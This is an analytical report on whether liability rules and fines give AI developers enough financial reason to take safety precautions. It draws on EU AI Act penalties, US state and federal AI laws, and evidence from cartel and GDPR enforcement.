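If a company can't pay all the damages, the law could make its shareholders pay the rest. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this in 1991 in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, with each shareholder paying in proportion to their holding. After the example developer's catastrophe, $940 billion would remain unpaid, so an investor with 1% of the shares would owe $9.4 billion. This liability would make the precautions worth their cost if the shareholders could together pay about $607 billion on top of the company's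 $60 billion.

Courts might not be able to collect from shareholders, and the investors with the most to lose would have good reason to sell their shares to people the courts could not reach. Limited liability lets people own small stakes in many companies without supervising each one. This benefit matters much less for a parent company, which already supervises its subsidiary. The case for making owners pay is therefore stronger for a parent company, and perhaps for a large corporate investor with influence over a developer, than for someone with a few shares in a pension fund.

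The law could also make a firm's lenders pay, but *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) found that holding them fully liable can make accidents more frequent. Che and Spier's taxi figures help explain this. If the lender had to pay whatever the victims could not collect from the owner, it would need a repayment of about $389 on its $300 loan to break even. The owner would then keep about $111 in a year without an accident, instead of $200, and so would have less to lose by driving carelessly. Pitchford concluded that making lenders liable for only part of the harm works better.

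That conclusion assumes that lenders cannot control how careful the borrower is. A lender that can inspect the business might insist on precautions before it lends. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) tested which effect is stronger. A 1990 ruling had exposed lenders in the southeastern United States to the cost of cleaning up their borrowers' pollution if they could influence how the borrower handled waste. In 1996 Congress removed most of this risk. Compared with plants elsewhere, those in the region then polluted their sites 13.7% more and were 17.54% more likely to break an environmental rule at least once. Their production did not change significantly, so lenders had apparently been making borrowers more careful.

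This is encouraging, but an average cleanup cost about $30 million, and lenders could learn to recognize a safe factory. They would find it harder to judge whether an AI model was safe, and a bank facing a share of a $1 trillion bill might refuse to lend.

### How AI developers differ

Most of this research concerns small firms or subsidiaries that own little. The leading AI developers are large companies with enough assets for ordinary liability to work for most accidents. They would also find it harder to shift the risk to a small separate company. If a developer trained and tested a risky model itself but sold it through a subsidiary, courts might well hold the developer directly liable, because it would resemble a parent company that ran its subsidiary's polluting plant.

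The $60 billion also leaves out the future profits that the owners could lose. Van ’t Veld and colleagues include these by using the company's market value to measure the owners' potential loss. At OpenAI's March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, the example developer's precautions would reduce its owners' expected losses by $270 million a year, five times the $54 million calculated from its assets. At a valuation of about $667 billion, the reduction would equal the cost of the precautions. A very valuable developer could therefore have a strong financial reason to prevent a catastrophe even if it couldn't pay for the harm.

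That reason is weaker than it looks because it relies on the disaster wiping out the shares, which might not happen if no one could identify the company as the cause or if a government rescued it. Owners would also weigh it against the gains from moving quickly. If the precautions delayed a release and cost the company $5 billion in a year, the company would have to be worth more than $5.5 trillion for the precautions to make financial sense to its owners.

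A loss-making developer's value depends on continued funding from investors. If they lose confidence, the owners soon have little left to protect and are more tempted by an early release that might save the company. Evidence on whether troubled companies behave this way is mixed. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution came mainly from plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts, and from companies whose executives were paid in ways that rewarded risk. But they cite several studies that contradict the theory, including Gormley and Matsa's *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2010), on companies whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens. If the theory holds for AI, a developer will be least careful when it is running out of money, and by then it may be unable to pay even a conduct-based fine.

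## How much can AI laws now take from a developer?

The EU can fine the example developer at most $1.2 billion for breaking its rules on AI models. California can take $1 million for each violation of its law on advanced AI, and from January 2027 New York will be able to take up to $3 million.

### The EU's fine for developers of models

Article 101 of the AI Act, in the amended text of July 2026 on the European Commission's website, caps the fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake by a careful company is not enough. Four kinds of failure count:

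- breaking a rule of the Act that applies to the developer, such as the duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failing to take a measure that the Commission has formally requested
- refusing the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate

Withholding evidence therefore carries the same maximum fine as skipping the safety work. This should make breaches easier to detect, because a developer that hides evidence from the Commission risks a large fine. But a company that already risks the maximum fine for a breach may have little more to lose by lying about it. The article doesn't say whether the Commission could impose a second full fine for the lie.

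The Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the developer has made, including under the industry's codes of practice, when it sets the amount. The article doesn't give a starting percentage like the one for cartels. It also doesn't include the two quantities in Becker's formula, the company's gain and its chance of being caught. The Commission could probably consider both, because the article requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

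The "preceding financial year" is presumably the year before the Commission's decision, as in competition cases. This makes the cap lower relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company. Anthropic had revenue of $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and EconoTimes put its annual run rate at $81 billion at the end of October. If revenue stayed at that rate through December, 2026 revenue would total about $53 billion. The largest possible fine in 2027 would then be $1.6 billion, or 2% of the October run rate.

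### From a request for documents to a fine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how a case proceeds. The Commission can start by asking for documents or for access to a model. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. This should make it harder for the developer to prepare the model for the tests, which is one source of error in the results.

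If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the confidential documents if they agree not to pass them on. The Commission then either adopts a decision or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if the developer gave it misleading information. In an emergency, it can act before opening proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market.

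A developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, though presumably not beyond the 3% cap.

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years begin when it stops. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the power to fine expires after ten years at the latest, not counting time the case spends before the Court. Once a decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money, and some events can extend that period.

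At the 10% yearly return assumed earlier, a $1.2 billion fine that arrives ten years after the breach matters to the example developer about as much as an immediate fine of $460 million. The cap is based on revenue shortly before the decision, so it rises just fast enough to offset the delay if the company's revenue also grows by 10% a year, but doesn't offset it at all if revenue has stalled.

Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 1 September the Commission sent requests for information on safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). By early December it had announced no fine under Article 101. Four months is too short to tell how likely a fine is, since even a simple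 case has to pass through all the steps above. The requests themselves may still have some effect, because a company that answers one misleadingly risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

### Fines and daily penalties for AI products

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI "system", which is a product built on one, such as a chatbot. Systems have their own fines under Article 99. The maximums below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, an online copy of the amended text:

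| Breach | Maximum fine | For the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI in a prohibited way, such as social scoring | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million | $2.8 billion |
| Breaking most other duties | 3% or €15 million | $1.2 billion |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million | $400 million |

A large company faces whichever of the two amounts is higher, and a small company or start-up faces whichever is lower. In July 2026 legislators extended the lower-amount rule to somewhat larger firms, except in fines for prohibited uses. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small developer of models can face the full €15 million.

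The percentages do not rise with the size of the possible harm. The EU could fine the example developer more than twice as much for running a social-scoring system as for neglecting the risk that its model might cause a catastrophe. However, Article 99 directs authorities to consider more of the factors that matter for deterrence: the company's financial gain from the breach, the damage, the company's cooperation, and whether it reported the breach itself.

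National authorities impose most of these fines. But the July amendments (EUR-Lex) gave the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model. These would normally include the leading developers' chatbots, while systems used by police forces and banks are among the exceptions.

For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalties, which accumulate daily until the company complies. It can use them to enforce an inspection, an order for information, a promise that the company has offered and the AI Office has made binding, or a decision that the company must correct a breach. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover for each day. (The wording is clumsy enough that someone could read it as 5% of *annual* turnover for each day, but a penalty of $2 billion a day for the example developer could hardly be "proportionate",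 as the same sentence requires.)

On the sensible reading, the example developer would owe up to $5.5 million a day, more than three times the $1.6 million or so a day that it saves by skipping its precautions. The penalty would also be much more certain than an ordinary fine, because the AI Office would already have caught the company and would be waiting for it to comply. At that rate, the total would pass $1.2 billion after 219 days and reach $2 billion after a full year.

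That would be a strong incentive, but it starts only after the AI Office has issued an order, so the company keeps whatever it saved before then. It also applies only to systems. The duties to evaluate the most capable models and protect them from theft are in the part of the Act on models, where Article 101 provides only for fines. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors that determine the amount, and the procedural regulation sets time limits for one, but neither gives the Commission the power to impose it on a developer of models. The phrase is probably left over from other EU laws that do grant that power.

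If a developer refuses to hand over documents about a model, the Commission can fine it but can't charge it for each further day of refusal. A company protecting a $5 billion launch might prefer to pay the fine. In that case, the Commission may do better to restrict the model.

### State penalties in America

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its penalties to "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

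New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same definition of a large developer. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, the attorney general has to sue, and the act gives private citizens no right to do so. A separate office can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement identifying itself and its main owners. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

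Both states began with higher maximum penalties. California legislators reduced the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's amendment cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier California bill would have tied penalties to the cost of a model's computing.

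The example developer earns $1 million in revenue every 13 minutes. If it had a 50% chance of having to pay, California would need to find about 1,200 violations, and New York about 400, before the expected penalties outweighed a year's savings from skipping the precautions. Neither statute defines a single violation, so an attorney general might argue that a developer commits a new one with every model or every missing report. But it is hard to see how one decision to skip a set of tests could become 1,200 violations.

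Another weakness in the two states' laws is that a large developer chooses the promises it can be penalized for breaking. It must publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover certain topics, including security and the use of outside evaluators, but if the example developer never wrote its $600 million of precautions into it, skipping them would break no promise. The developer can also weaken an existing promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

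However, most of the duties in the two laws cost little to meet, since they consist largely of publishing documents, reporting incidents and telling the truth about risks. A large company would probably publish a report on a new model to avoid a $1 million penalty and the embarrassment of a state lawsuit. Both laws also leave other legal duties in place, so victims can still claim damages.

### Daily fines in bills before Congress

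Several federal proposals would fine developers for each day of a violation. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI safety board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reports. One violation lasting a year would cost up to $91 million. The penalties could exceed the example developer's $600 million in savings only if it committed at least seven such violations at once, assuming it was certain to pay. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

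A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation. A single breach lasting a year could bring a fine of up to $365 million by the first account and $1 million by the second. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which could remove the penalties in California and New York.

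Two other Senate bills would set minimum daily fines. Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to register a new model and give its weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before launch. A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's bill would require federal testing of the most advanced systems and impose fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

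A minimum fine is an unusual choice for such large companies. It guarantees that a breach costs the developer something. But at $1 million a day, the example developer would still come out ahead, because skipping its precautions saves it about $1.6 million a day. Only a fine well above Hawley's minimum would change its decision.

### What the maximums mean for particular companies

The next table shows the caps on fines under laws already passed for three leading developers, the example developer and an invented start-up with €50 million in revenue. The caps for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on their annualized revenue from October 2026, so they would apply after a full year at that level. Google's are based on the 2025 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, on the assumption that the whole group's sales count.

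| Developer | Yearly revenue | Largest EU fine for a model | Share of revenue | Largest state penalty for one violation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example developer | $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 3% | $3 million | 0.0075% |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 3% | $3 million | 0.006% |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | $2.4 billion | 3% | $3 million | 0.0037% |
| Google | about $400 billion | $12 billion | 3% | $3 million | 0.00075% |
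| Invented start-up | €50 million | €15 million | 30% | none | none |

The state penalty, $3 million, is New York's for a second or later violation. It is the same for every large developer, so it matters least to the richest one. Reding described this problem when France fined Google 0.0003% of its turnover. For Google today, $3 million is more than twice that share of turnover, but still under 0.001%.

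By contrast, the start-up is too small for either state's penalties, but the EU could fine it almost a third of its revenue, because the fixed €15 million is more than 3% of any revenue below €500 million.

A fine that is large relative to a developer's revenue can be small relative to its funds. If investors had put €2 billion into the start-up, the EU's maximum fine would be less than 1% of the money raised, and the company could pay it easily. The $2.4 billion in Anthropic's row is about 1.9% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in the company's share-offering documents, and the example developer's cap is 2% of its reachable assets. New York's $3 million would be around 0.002% of Anthropic's cash.

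### The laws' own definition of a catastrophe

California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. California's maximum penalty is a thousandth of that $1 billion, and New York's higher figure is three thousandths. The AI Act sets no monetary threshold for harm, but the example developer's EU cap of $1.2 billion happens to be slightly above the American one.

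The state penalties could be smaller than the harm and still be high enough, because a conduct-based fine only has to encourage enough care. Suppose a precaution would eliminate a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage, which makes it worth $10 million a year to society. A 50% chance of paying California's $1 million penalty would give the example developer reason to spend only $500,000 on it. If victims can prove their case, the threat of damages would give the developer reason to spend the full $10 million, because it can afford to pay $1 billion. A 50% chance of the EU's maximum fine would give it reason to spend up to $600 million, far more than enough.

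At this size of harm, ordinary liability provides most of the incentive to take precautions that the state penalties cannot. For a catastrophe a thousand times larger, liability is far less than the cost of the precautions, and the state penalties add almost nothing to it. Only the EU's maximum fine comes close to that cost.

The duty to report incidents has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Reporting a serious incident just before a $5 billion launch might delay the launch or scare off customers. Hiding it would risk a $1 million penalty in California, and the same in New York for a first violation. Whistleblowers make hiding an incident riskier, and SB 53 protects the employees who assess these dangers if they report them, but the penalty itself would hardly affect the developer's decision.

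## Have revenue-capped fines deterred cartels?

The EU has fined cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up markets, for far longer than it has regulated AI. Economists have compared hundreds of these fines with what the companies gained, so cartels are the best available test of fines capped at a percentage of revenue. Higher fines seem to have restrained cartels somewhat, but many companies still made more from price-fixing than they could expect to pay for it.

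### How the Commission calculates a cartel fine

The European Commission's current method for setting fines dates from 2006. The Commission had come to consider fines under its 1998 guidelines too low for large companies, repeat offenders and long cartels with large sales. The current method multiplies a share of the company's yearly sales of the cartel's product by the number of years the cartel lasted, adds a share of one year's sales, adjusts the total and applies the 10% cap. The added share is an "entry fee", meant to deter companies from even trying a cartel.

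Suppose a company fixed the price of a product for six years and sold €100 million of it a year. At a rate of 18%, the fine would be €108 million for the six years plus an €18 million entry fee, or €126 million in total. If the company's total turnover is €2 billion, the cap is €200 million and the company pays the full fine. If its turnover is €500 million, the cap reduces the fine to €50 million, and a seventh year of price-fixing would not have increased it.

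At these rates, the cap applies whenever the cartel's product makes up more than about 8% of the company's turnover. When the guidelines came out, Bos and Schinkel (2006) warned that the cap would apply even at such low shares and leave the Commission little scope to use its new method. They were partly right. In *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019*, Veljanovski (2023) counts 54 firms whose fines the cap reduced, about a fifth of the 272 companies in the decade's cases.

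### Companies that cannot pay

The European Commission reduces a fine for inability to pay only if the fine threatens the company's survival, insolvency would destroy much of the value of its assets, and there are "specific economic and social circumstances". Many companies applied after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010, 45% of penalized companies asked for a reduction, and just under a third of the requests succeeded, according to an article on VoxEU. The Commission responded by becoming stricter. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Inability to pay* (2013) reports that applicants then had to supply five years of financial data and projections for the current year and the next two. Veljanovski finds only ten reductions between 2010 and 2019.

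These reductions formalize the judgment-proof problem, because the authority agrees in advance not to collect more than a company can pay. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of a $1.2 billion fine but could pay only $300 million. If it expects the Commission to reduce the fine to that amount, its expected penalty falls from $600 million to $150 million. The owners would also keep a company they would have lost in bankruptcy, so a reduction can weaken deterrence by more than the unpaid part of the fine alone would.

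Levenstein and Suslow (2010) accept that authorities should consider ability to pay, since the purpose of the law is to promote competition. But they point out that doing so after an offence also weakens the deterrent to forming cartels, and they want other policy changes to make up for this. Houba, Motchenkova and Wen (2011), in *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence*, model a law that never imposes a fine large enough to bankrupt a company. Cartels then always keep some of their extra profit, and the best the law can do is make a small price increase more attractive than a large one.

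The policy led to only ten reductions in a decade, so it probably did little to weaken cartel deterrence as a whole. It could matter more for AI start-ups because, as Trout pointed out, their assets would fetch little in a bankruptcy. A struggling developer could therefore easily meet the condition about lost value if the Commission applied the same test to AI fines.

### How often do authorities catch cartels?

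Nobody knows how many cartels escape, so economists infer the chance of detection from the ones that authorities catch. In 1991 Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard studied US price-fixing indictments from 1961 to 1988. They assumed that cartels form and end at random but at steady rates, worked out how long the cartels would last, and inferred from the number caught that the chance of detection was at most 13 to 17% a year. Combe, Monnier and Legal studied the same question for the EU in 2008, and most researchers now treat 15% as a rough upper limit.

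This figure applies only to cartels that authorities eventually caught, because the others are not in the data. If authorities had a 15% chance of catching any given cartel each year, they would catch 73% of cartels within eight years. Earlier studies put the overall share caught at 10 to 33%, so the yearly chance for a typical cartel is probably well below 15%.

### Evidence that cartels still paid

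Smuda (2014), in *Cartel Overcharges and the Deterrent Effect of EU Competition Law*, collected 191 estimates of how much European cartels had raised prices. The median overcharge was 18.37% of the selling price, and the average cartel lasted more than eight years. In the working-paper version, Smuda (2012) compared the cartels' gains with the fines allowed under the 2006 guidelines. The gain exceeded the expected punishment in 67% of cases, even with the highest estimates of the chance of detection and the highest fines. However, most of the cartels ended before 2006, so they set their prices under a more lenient system. Companies that expected the higher fines might have behaved differently.

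A study by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, examined fines that the Commission imposed between 2001 and 2012. For 63 companies with published sales figures, it compared the fine with the estimated extra profit from the cartel, discounting both to the date when the cartel began. On the most cautious assumptions, the fine was lower than the extra profit for 27 companies, or 43%. These companies would have gained from price-fixing even if they had been certain to be caught.

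The result depends heavily on how profitable the cartels were. The cautious estimate assumes that they raised prices by 15% and earned extra profits of 7.4% of sales. If they raised prices by 30% and lost fewer customers, the extra profits were 18.1% of sales and the fine was too low in 81% of cases. The second profit figure is almost two and a half times the first, although the article on VoxEU describes it as "slightly higher". The study also leaves out damage to a company's reputation, and companies that publish their sales may not be typical.

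Part of the shortfall comes from delay. The Commission took four to six years to finish a case, so a company could expect its fine 10 to 20 years after deciding to break the law. By then the managers responsible might have changed jobs or retired. Bruegel estimated that halving the length of investigations would raise the average fine's value, discounted to the start of the cartel, by about 10%. Investigations have since become longer, averaging 5.5 years in 2017 to 2019 compared with 3.8 years earlier in the decade, according to Veljanovski.

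Research on cartels worldwide also suggests that penalties do not match the harm. Yuliya Bolotova and John Connor found in a 2008 study that fines and damages together averaged 18.9% of a cartel's sales, while the average overcharge was 27.8%. The median penalty was 4.9%. Cartels that raised prices more tended to pay less, possibly because they had more reason to plead guilty or to cooperate in return for a lower fine.

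### Why another model finds many fines high enough

*Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (Combe and Monnier, 2011) found that only one of 64 European Commission fines was large enough to deter, but *Are cartel fines optimal?* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2015) concluded that a significant number of recent fines were sufficient. The two studies disagree mainly about how to combine a yearly chance of detection with profits earned over many years.

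Combe and Monnier add up a cartel's profits over its whole life and divide them by the chance of detection in a single year. This makes a long cartel look much safer than it is, because its members risk detection every year. Allain and colleagues ask whether a company would gain by staying in the cartel for one more year. If another year adds profit worth 7% of sales and the chance of detection is 15%, a fine of more than 47% of a year's sales makes leaving the better choice. Fear that a member will leave or undercut the others can then break up the cartel or stop it from forming.

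The choice of method has a large effect on an eight-year cartel with these figures:

| Method | Fine needed, as a share of one year's sales |
|---|---|
| Eight years' profit divided by the yearly chance of detection (Combe and Monnier) | 373% |
| Eight years' profit divided by the chance of detection over all eight years | 77% |
| One year's profit divided by the yearly chance of detection (Allain and colleagues) | 47% |

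Under the 2006 guidelines, an 18% rate would produce a fine of 162% of a year's sales before any adjustments or the cap. That is more than three times the fine Allain and colleagues require, but less than half the fine Combe and Monnier require.

Allain and colleagues are right that a profit earned over eight years should not be compared with one year's risk of detection. But their results are less reassuring than their conclusion. In the fuller working paper, Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013) test 121 fines from Commission decisions between 2005 and 2010 and find that roughly 30 to 80% were high enough to deter cartels, depending on the assumptions. The share was 44% assuming that cartels raised prices by 20%, that normal competition would have allowed a 20% markup over cost, and that customers responded moderately to prices. It fell to 33% if the yearly chance of detection was 10% instead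 of 15%. Some fines were far above the level needed for deterrence and others far below it.

The model also makes leaving a cartel more attractive than it really is. In the model, a company that leaves undetected never pays a fine, but the Commission can open an investigation up to five years after a cartel ends. In about half of the cartels Veljanovski studied, the companies appeared to have stopped colluding before anyone reported them.

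A more serious problem for judging capped fines is that the study mostly used amounts calculated before the Commission adjusted the fines, applied the 10% cap and reduced them for companies that cooperated. The study therefore tests the formula in the guidelines more than the sums companies had to pay.

### Did the higher fines lower cartel prices?

All of these studies compare fines with estimated profits. *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025) looks for a change in behaviour instead. It uses a worldwide database of cartels and a method called difference-in-differences to compare how overcharges changed in the EU after 2006 with how they changed elsewhere. If overcharges would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups, any difference in how they changed can be attributed to the new guidelines.

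Overcharges fell by about 10 percentage points in the EU and rose by about 11 elsewhere, a relative fall of about 21 points for the EU. Over the same period, EU fines as a share of sales rose by 6.3 percentage points relative to those elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that large price increases attract attention, so companies facing higher fines raised prices more cautiously.

This is the best evidence that capped fines influence cartels, but it is weak. The estimate comes from 210 observations, and the model explains only about 12% of the variation in overcharges. If the guidelines had no effect, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing a difference this large. The 21-point fall is also suspiciously large, since it is about equal to the entire average overcharge that Smuda found in Europe.

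The study also counts a cartel under the new system if it ended in 2006 or later, although the guidelines took effect only in September 2006. A cartel that fixed prices from 1998 to 2006 would therefore count as evidence of how companies responded to rules that hardly applied to it. The overcharge figures are other researchers' estimates, made by many different methods. And even if the cartels that authorities caught had become more cautious, the total number of cartels might not have fallen.

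In Veljanovski's figures, only seven of the 272 companies were repeat offenders, and only two of those had a previous conviction. This could mean that companies obey the law after being fined, or that few are caught twice because the chance of detection is low.

### Leniency, damages and prison

Fines are only part of what a cartel risks. The Commission's most productive tool is leniency. The first member to provide enough evidence can escape its fine entirely, and later ones can have theirs reduced by up to 50%. According to Veljanovski, the Commission relied exclusively on such whistleblowers to detect cartels between 2010 and 2019, and it gave 61 of them full immunity.

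Leniency and a 10% discount for companies that settle together reduced fines by €17.8 billion over the decade, more than the €16.3 billion that companies paid. Five whistleblowers avoided €5.75 billion, and four of them would otherwise have received the largest fine in their cartel. In theory, leniency can still improve deterrence, because each cartel member has to worry that another will confess first. In Allain and colleagues' model, when the yearly chance of detection is 15%, immunity for a member that reports the cartel lowers the fine needed for deterrence by 15%, even if it doesn't make detection more likely.

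Customers can also sue for damages. A 2014 EU directive made this easier, but Haucap and colleagues found no effect on overcharges. Their estimate was close to zero but very imprecise, and many cartels in their data, which ends in 2017, would have set their prices before the directive could influence them. Damages play a larger part in the United States. Bolotova and Connor found that the EU imposed the highest fines, but that American penalties were higher once they included payments to victims.

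Some countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, have criminal penalties for individuals who take part in serious cartels. The threat of prison does not depend on the company's assets, so it can influence managers even when the company could not pay a large fine. It can also apply to managers who leave before the company pays. None of the studies above separates the effect of prison from that of fines, but economists who find fines inadequate often see personal penalties as a way to provide the missing deterrence.

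### What carries over to AI developers

Like a cartel member, a developer that skips a required test to save money breaks the rule deliberately, profits from doing so and can repeat the breach every year. The cartel evidence suggests that such a company would respond to a larger fine, but that a cap can leave the breach profitable.

For the example developer, competition law's 10% cap would allow a fine of $4 billion. With a 15% chance of a fine each year, the expected penalty would be $600 million, the same amount the company saves by skipping its precautions. The AI Act's 3% cap would reduce the expected penalty to $180 million, less than a third of the savings.

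Breaches by AI developers may be easier to detect than cartels. A competition authority has to find secret agreements in any industry, while the Commission sent its first round of AI requests to just over 30 companies and can demand their documents. But leniency would probably work less well. Cartel members hold evidence against one another and compete to report it, whereas a developer can skip a test without any other company knowing. The closest equivalent to a cartel member who reports is an employee who reveals the breach. Some economists have proposed paying individual informants as well as companies for exposing cartels, and payments to individuals would be easier to apply to AI than leniency for companies.

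Prison could deter a manager from lying to the authority about a test. It is less suitable for an honest misjudgment about a model's safety, and it might make engineers reluctant to write down their doubts. Fines have a similar limit, because a company can compare the savings with the fine only if it knows it is taking a forbidden risk. Studies of price-fixing provide little evidence about companies that overlook a danger.

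Cartels and AI catastrophes also differ in how much harm they do relative to the company's gain. A cartel's gain is close to its customers' loss, because most of the overcharge is money that moves from the customers to the cartel. A fine of several times the gain would therefore cover most of the damage. The example developer's catastrophe would do about 1,700 times as much damage as the company saves in a year, so a fine of several times the savings would cover almost none of it.

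The authority also could not use catastrophes to find out whether its fines were high enough. The Commission had eight years of cases under the 1998 guidelines before it replaced them. The AI authority would have to judge its fines by how often developers break the rules, which requires inspections even when nothing has gone wrong.

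## Have GDPR fines changed what companies do?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organizations handle personal data since May 2018. Its fines, like the AI Act's, are conduct-based. At least some companies have changed their practices after an authority acted, but it is hard to tell how much of that change the fines caused. The largest fines have been far below the legal maximum and have usually come years after the breach. Ireland, which has imposed more than half of the total, has collected about half a percent of what it imposed.

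### How turnover becomes a fine

The GDPR sets two caps on fines, as summarized in Hunton Privacy Blog's *EDPB publishes guidelines on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2022). For some violations, such as poor security, the maximum is 2% of worldwide annual turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. For others, such as using personal data without a legal basis, it is 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher.

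National authorities impose the fines and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), an authority first chooses a starting amount, which is a share of the cap that depends on how serious the breach was. It then adjusts for factors such as earlier breaches, and finally asks whether the result is proportionate and large enough to deter. With a 4% cap, the starting amounts would be:

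| Seriousness | Share of the cap | Share of turnover | For a company with the example developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 10% | up to 0.4% | up to $160 million |
| Medium | 10 to 20% | 0.4 to 0.8% | $160 million to $320 million |
| High | 20 to 100% | 0.8 to 4% | $320 million to $1.6 billion |

Unlike in cartel cases, the cap here determines the starting amount, so a higher cap would also raise ordinary fines.

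Authorities can set a much lower starting amount for small companies. In one of the EDPB's examples, a dating app with €500,000 in turnover sells its customers' sensitive data. The cap is €20 million, forty times the app's turnover, and the fine for a serious breach would normally start between €4 million and that cap. The authority uses 0.25% of that, so the fine starts between €10,000 and €50,000.

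A subsidiary's fine can be much larger if it is based on the whole group's turnover. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the Danish furniture retailer in 2025, a Danish court recalculated the fine using the group's turnover, which raised it from about €13,300 to €200,700, according to the EDPB's annual report (2026). A company can also receive separate fines for separate breaches, so the total can exceed 4% of turnover, as Elvinger Hoss' *Calculation of fines under the GDPR* explains.

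### How close the fines come to the cap

European authorities had imposed €7.1 billion in fines by 10 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). That total includes some French fines under other privacy laws and a €746 million fine on Amazon that a court has since annulled. Ireland has since fined Google €403 million. It also fined the company behind Tinder €11 million in November 2026, according to the EDPB's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026).

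A few very large fines make up most of the money. The EDPB's country figures for 2025 add up to 2,161 fines worth about €1.16 billion. Ireland and France imposed only 88 of these fines but accounted for 88% of the money. Slovakia imposed 542 fines, which averaged €865.

Even the largest fines look small next to the revenue of the companies concerned. The table converts euros at DLA Piper's rate of $1.18 and uses each group's revenue in the year before the fine:

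| Company and year of fine | Fine | Group revenue | Share of revenue | Share of the 4% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | €1.2 billion | $117 billion | 1.2% | 30% |
| Amazon, 2021 (annulled) | €746 million | $386 billion | 0.2% | 6% |
| Google, 2026 | €403 million | about $400 billion | 0.1% | 3% |

Meta's fine is the largest under the GDPR so far. Google's €403 million total combines eight fines, but it falls within the guidelines' starting range for a single breach of low seriousness. The Irish authority may have reduced the amount at a later step. None of these three penalties came close to the GDPR's cap, although some cartel fines have reached the cap that applies to them.

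### How often and how quickly authorities fine

noyb, an Austrian group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, found in *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* that only 1.3% of cases before national authorities ended in a fine. Decision Marketing's *Just 1.3% of GDPR investigations lead to fine* gives the rates by country for 2018 to 2023: 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. Ireland and France are among the countries that fine least often, though they have imposed the largest total fines.

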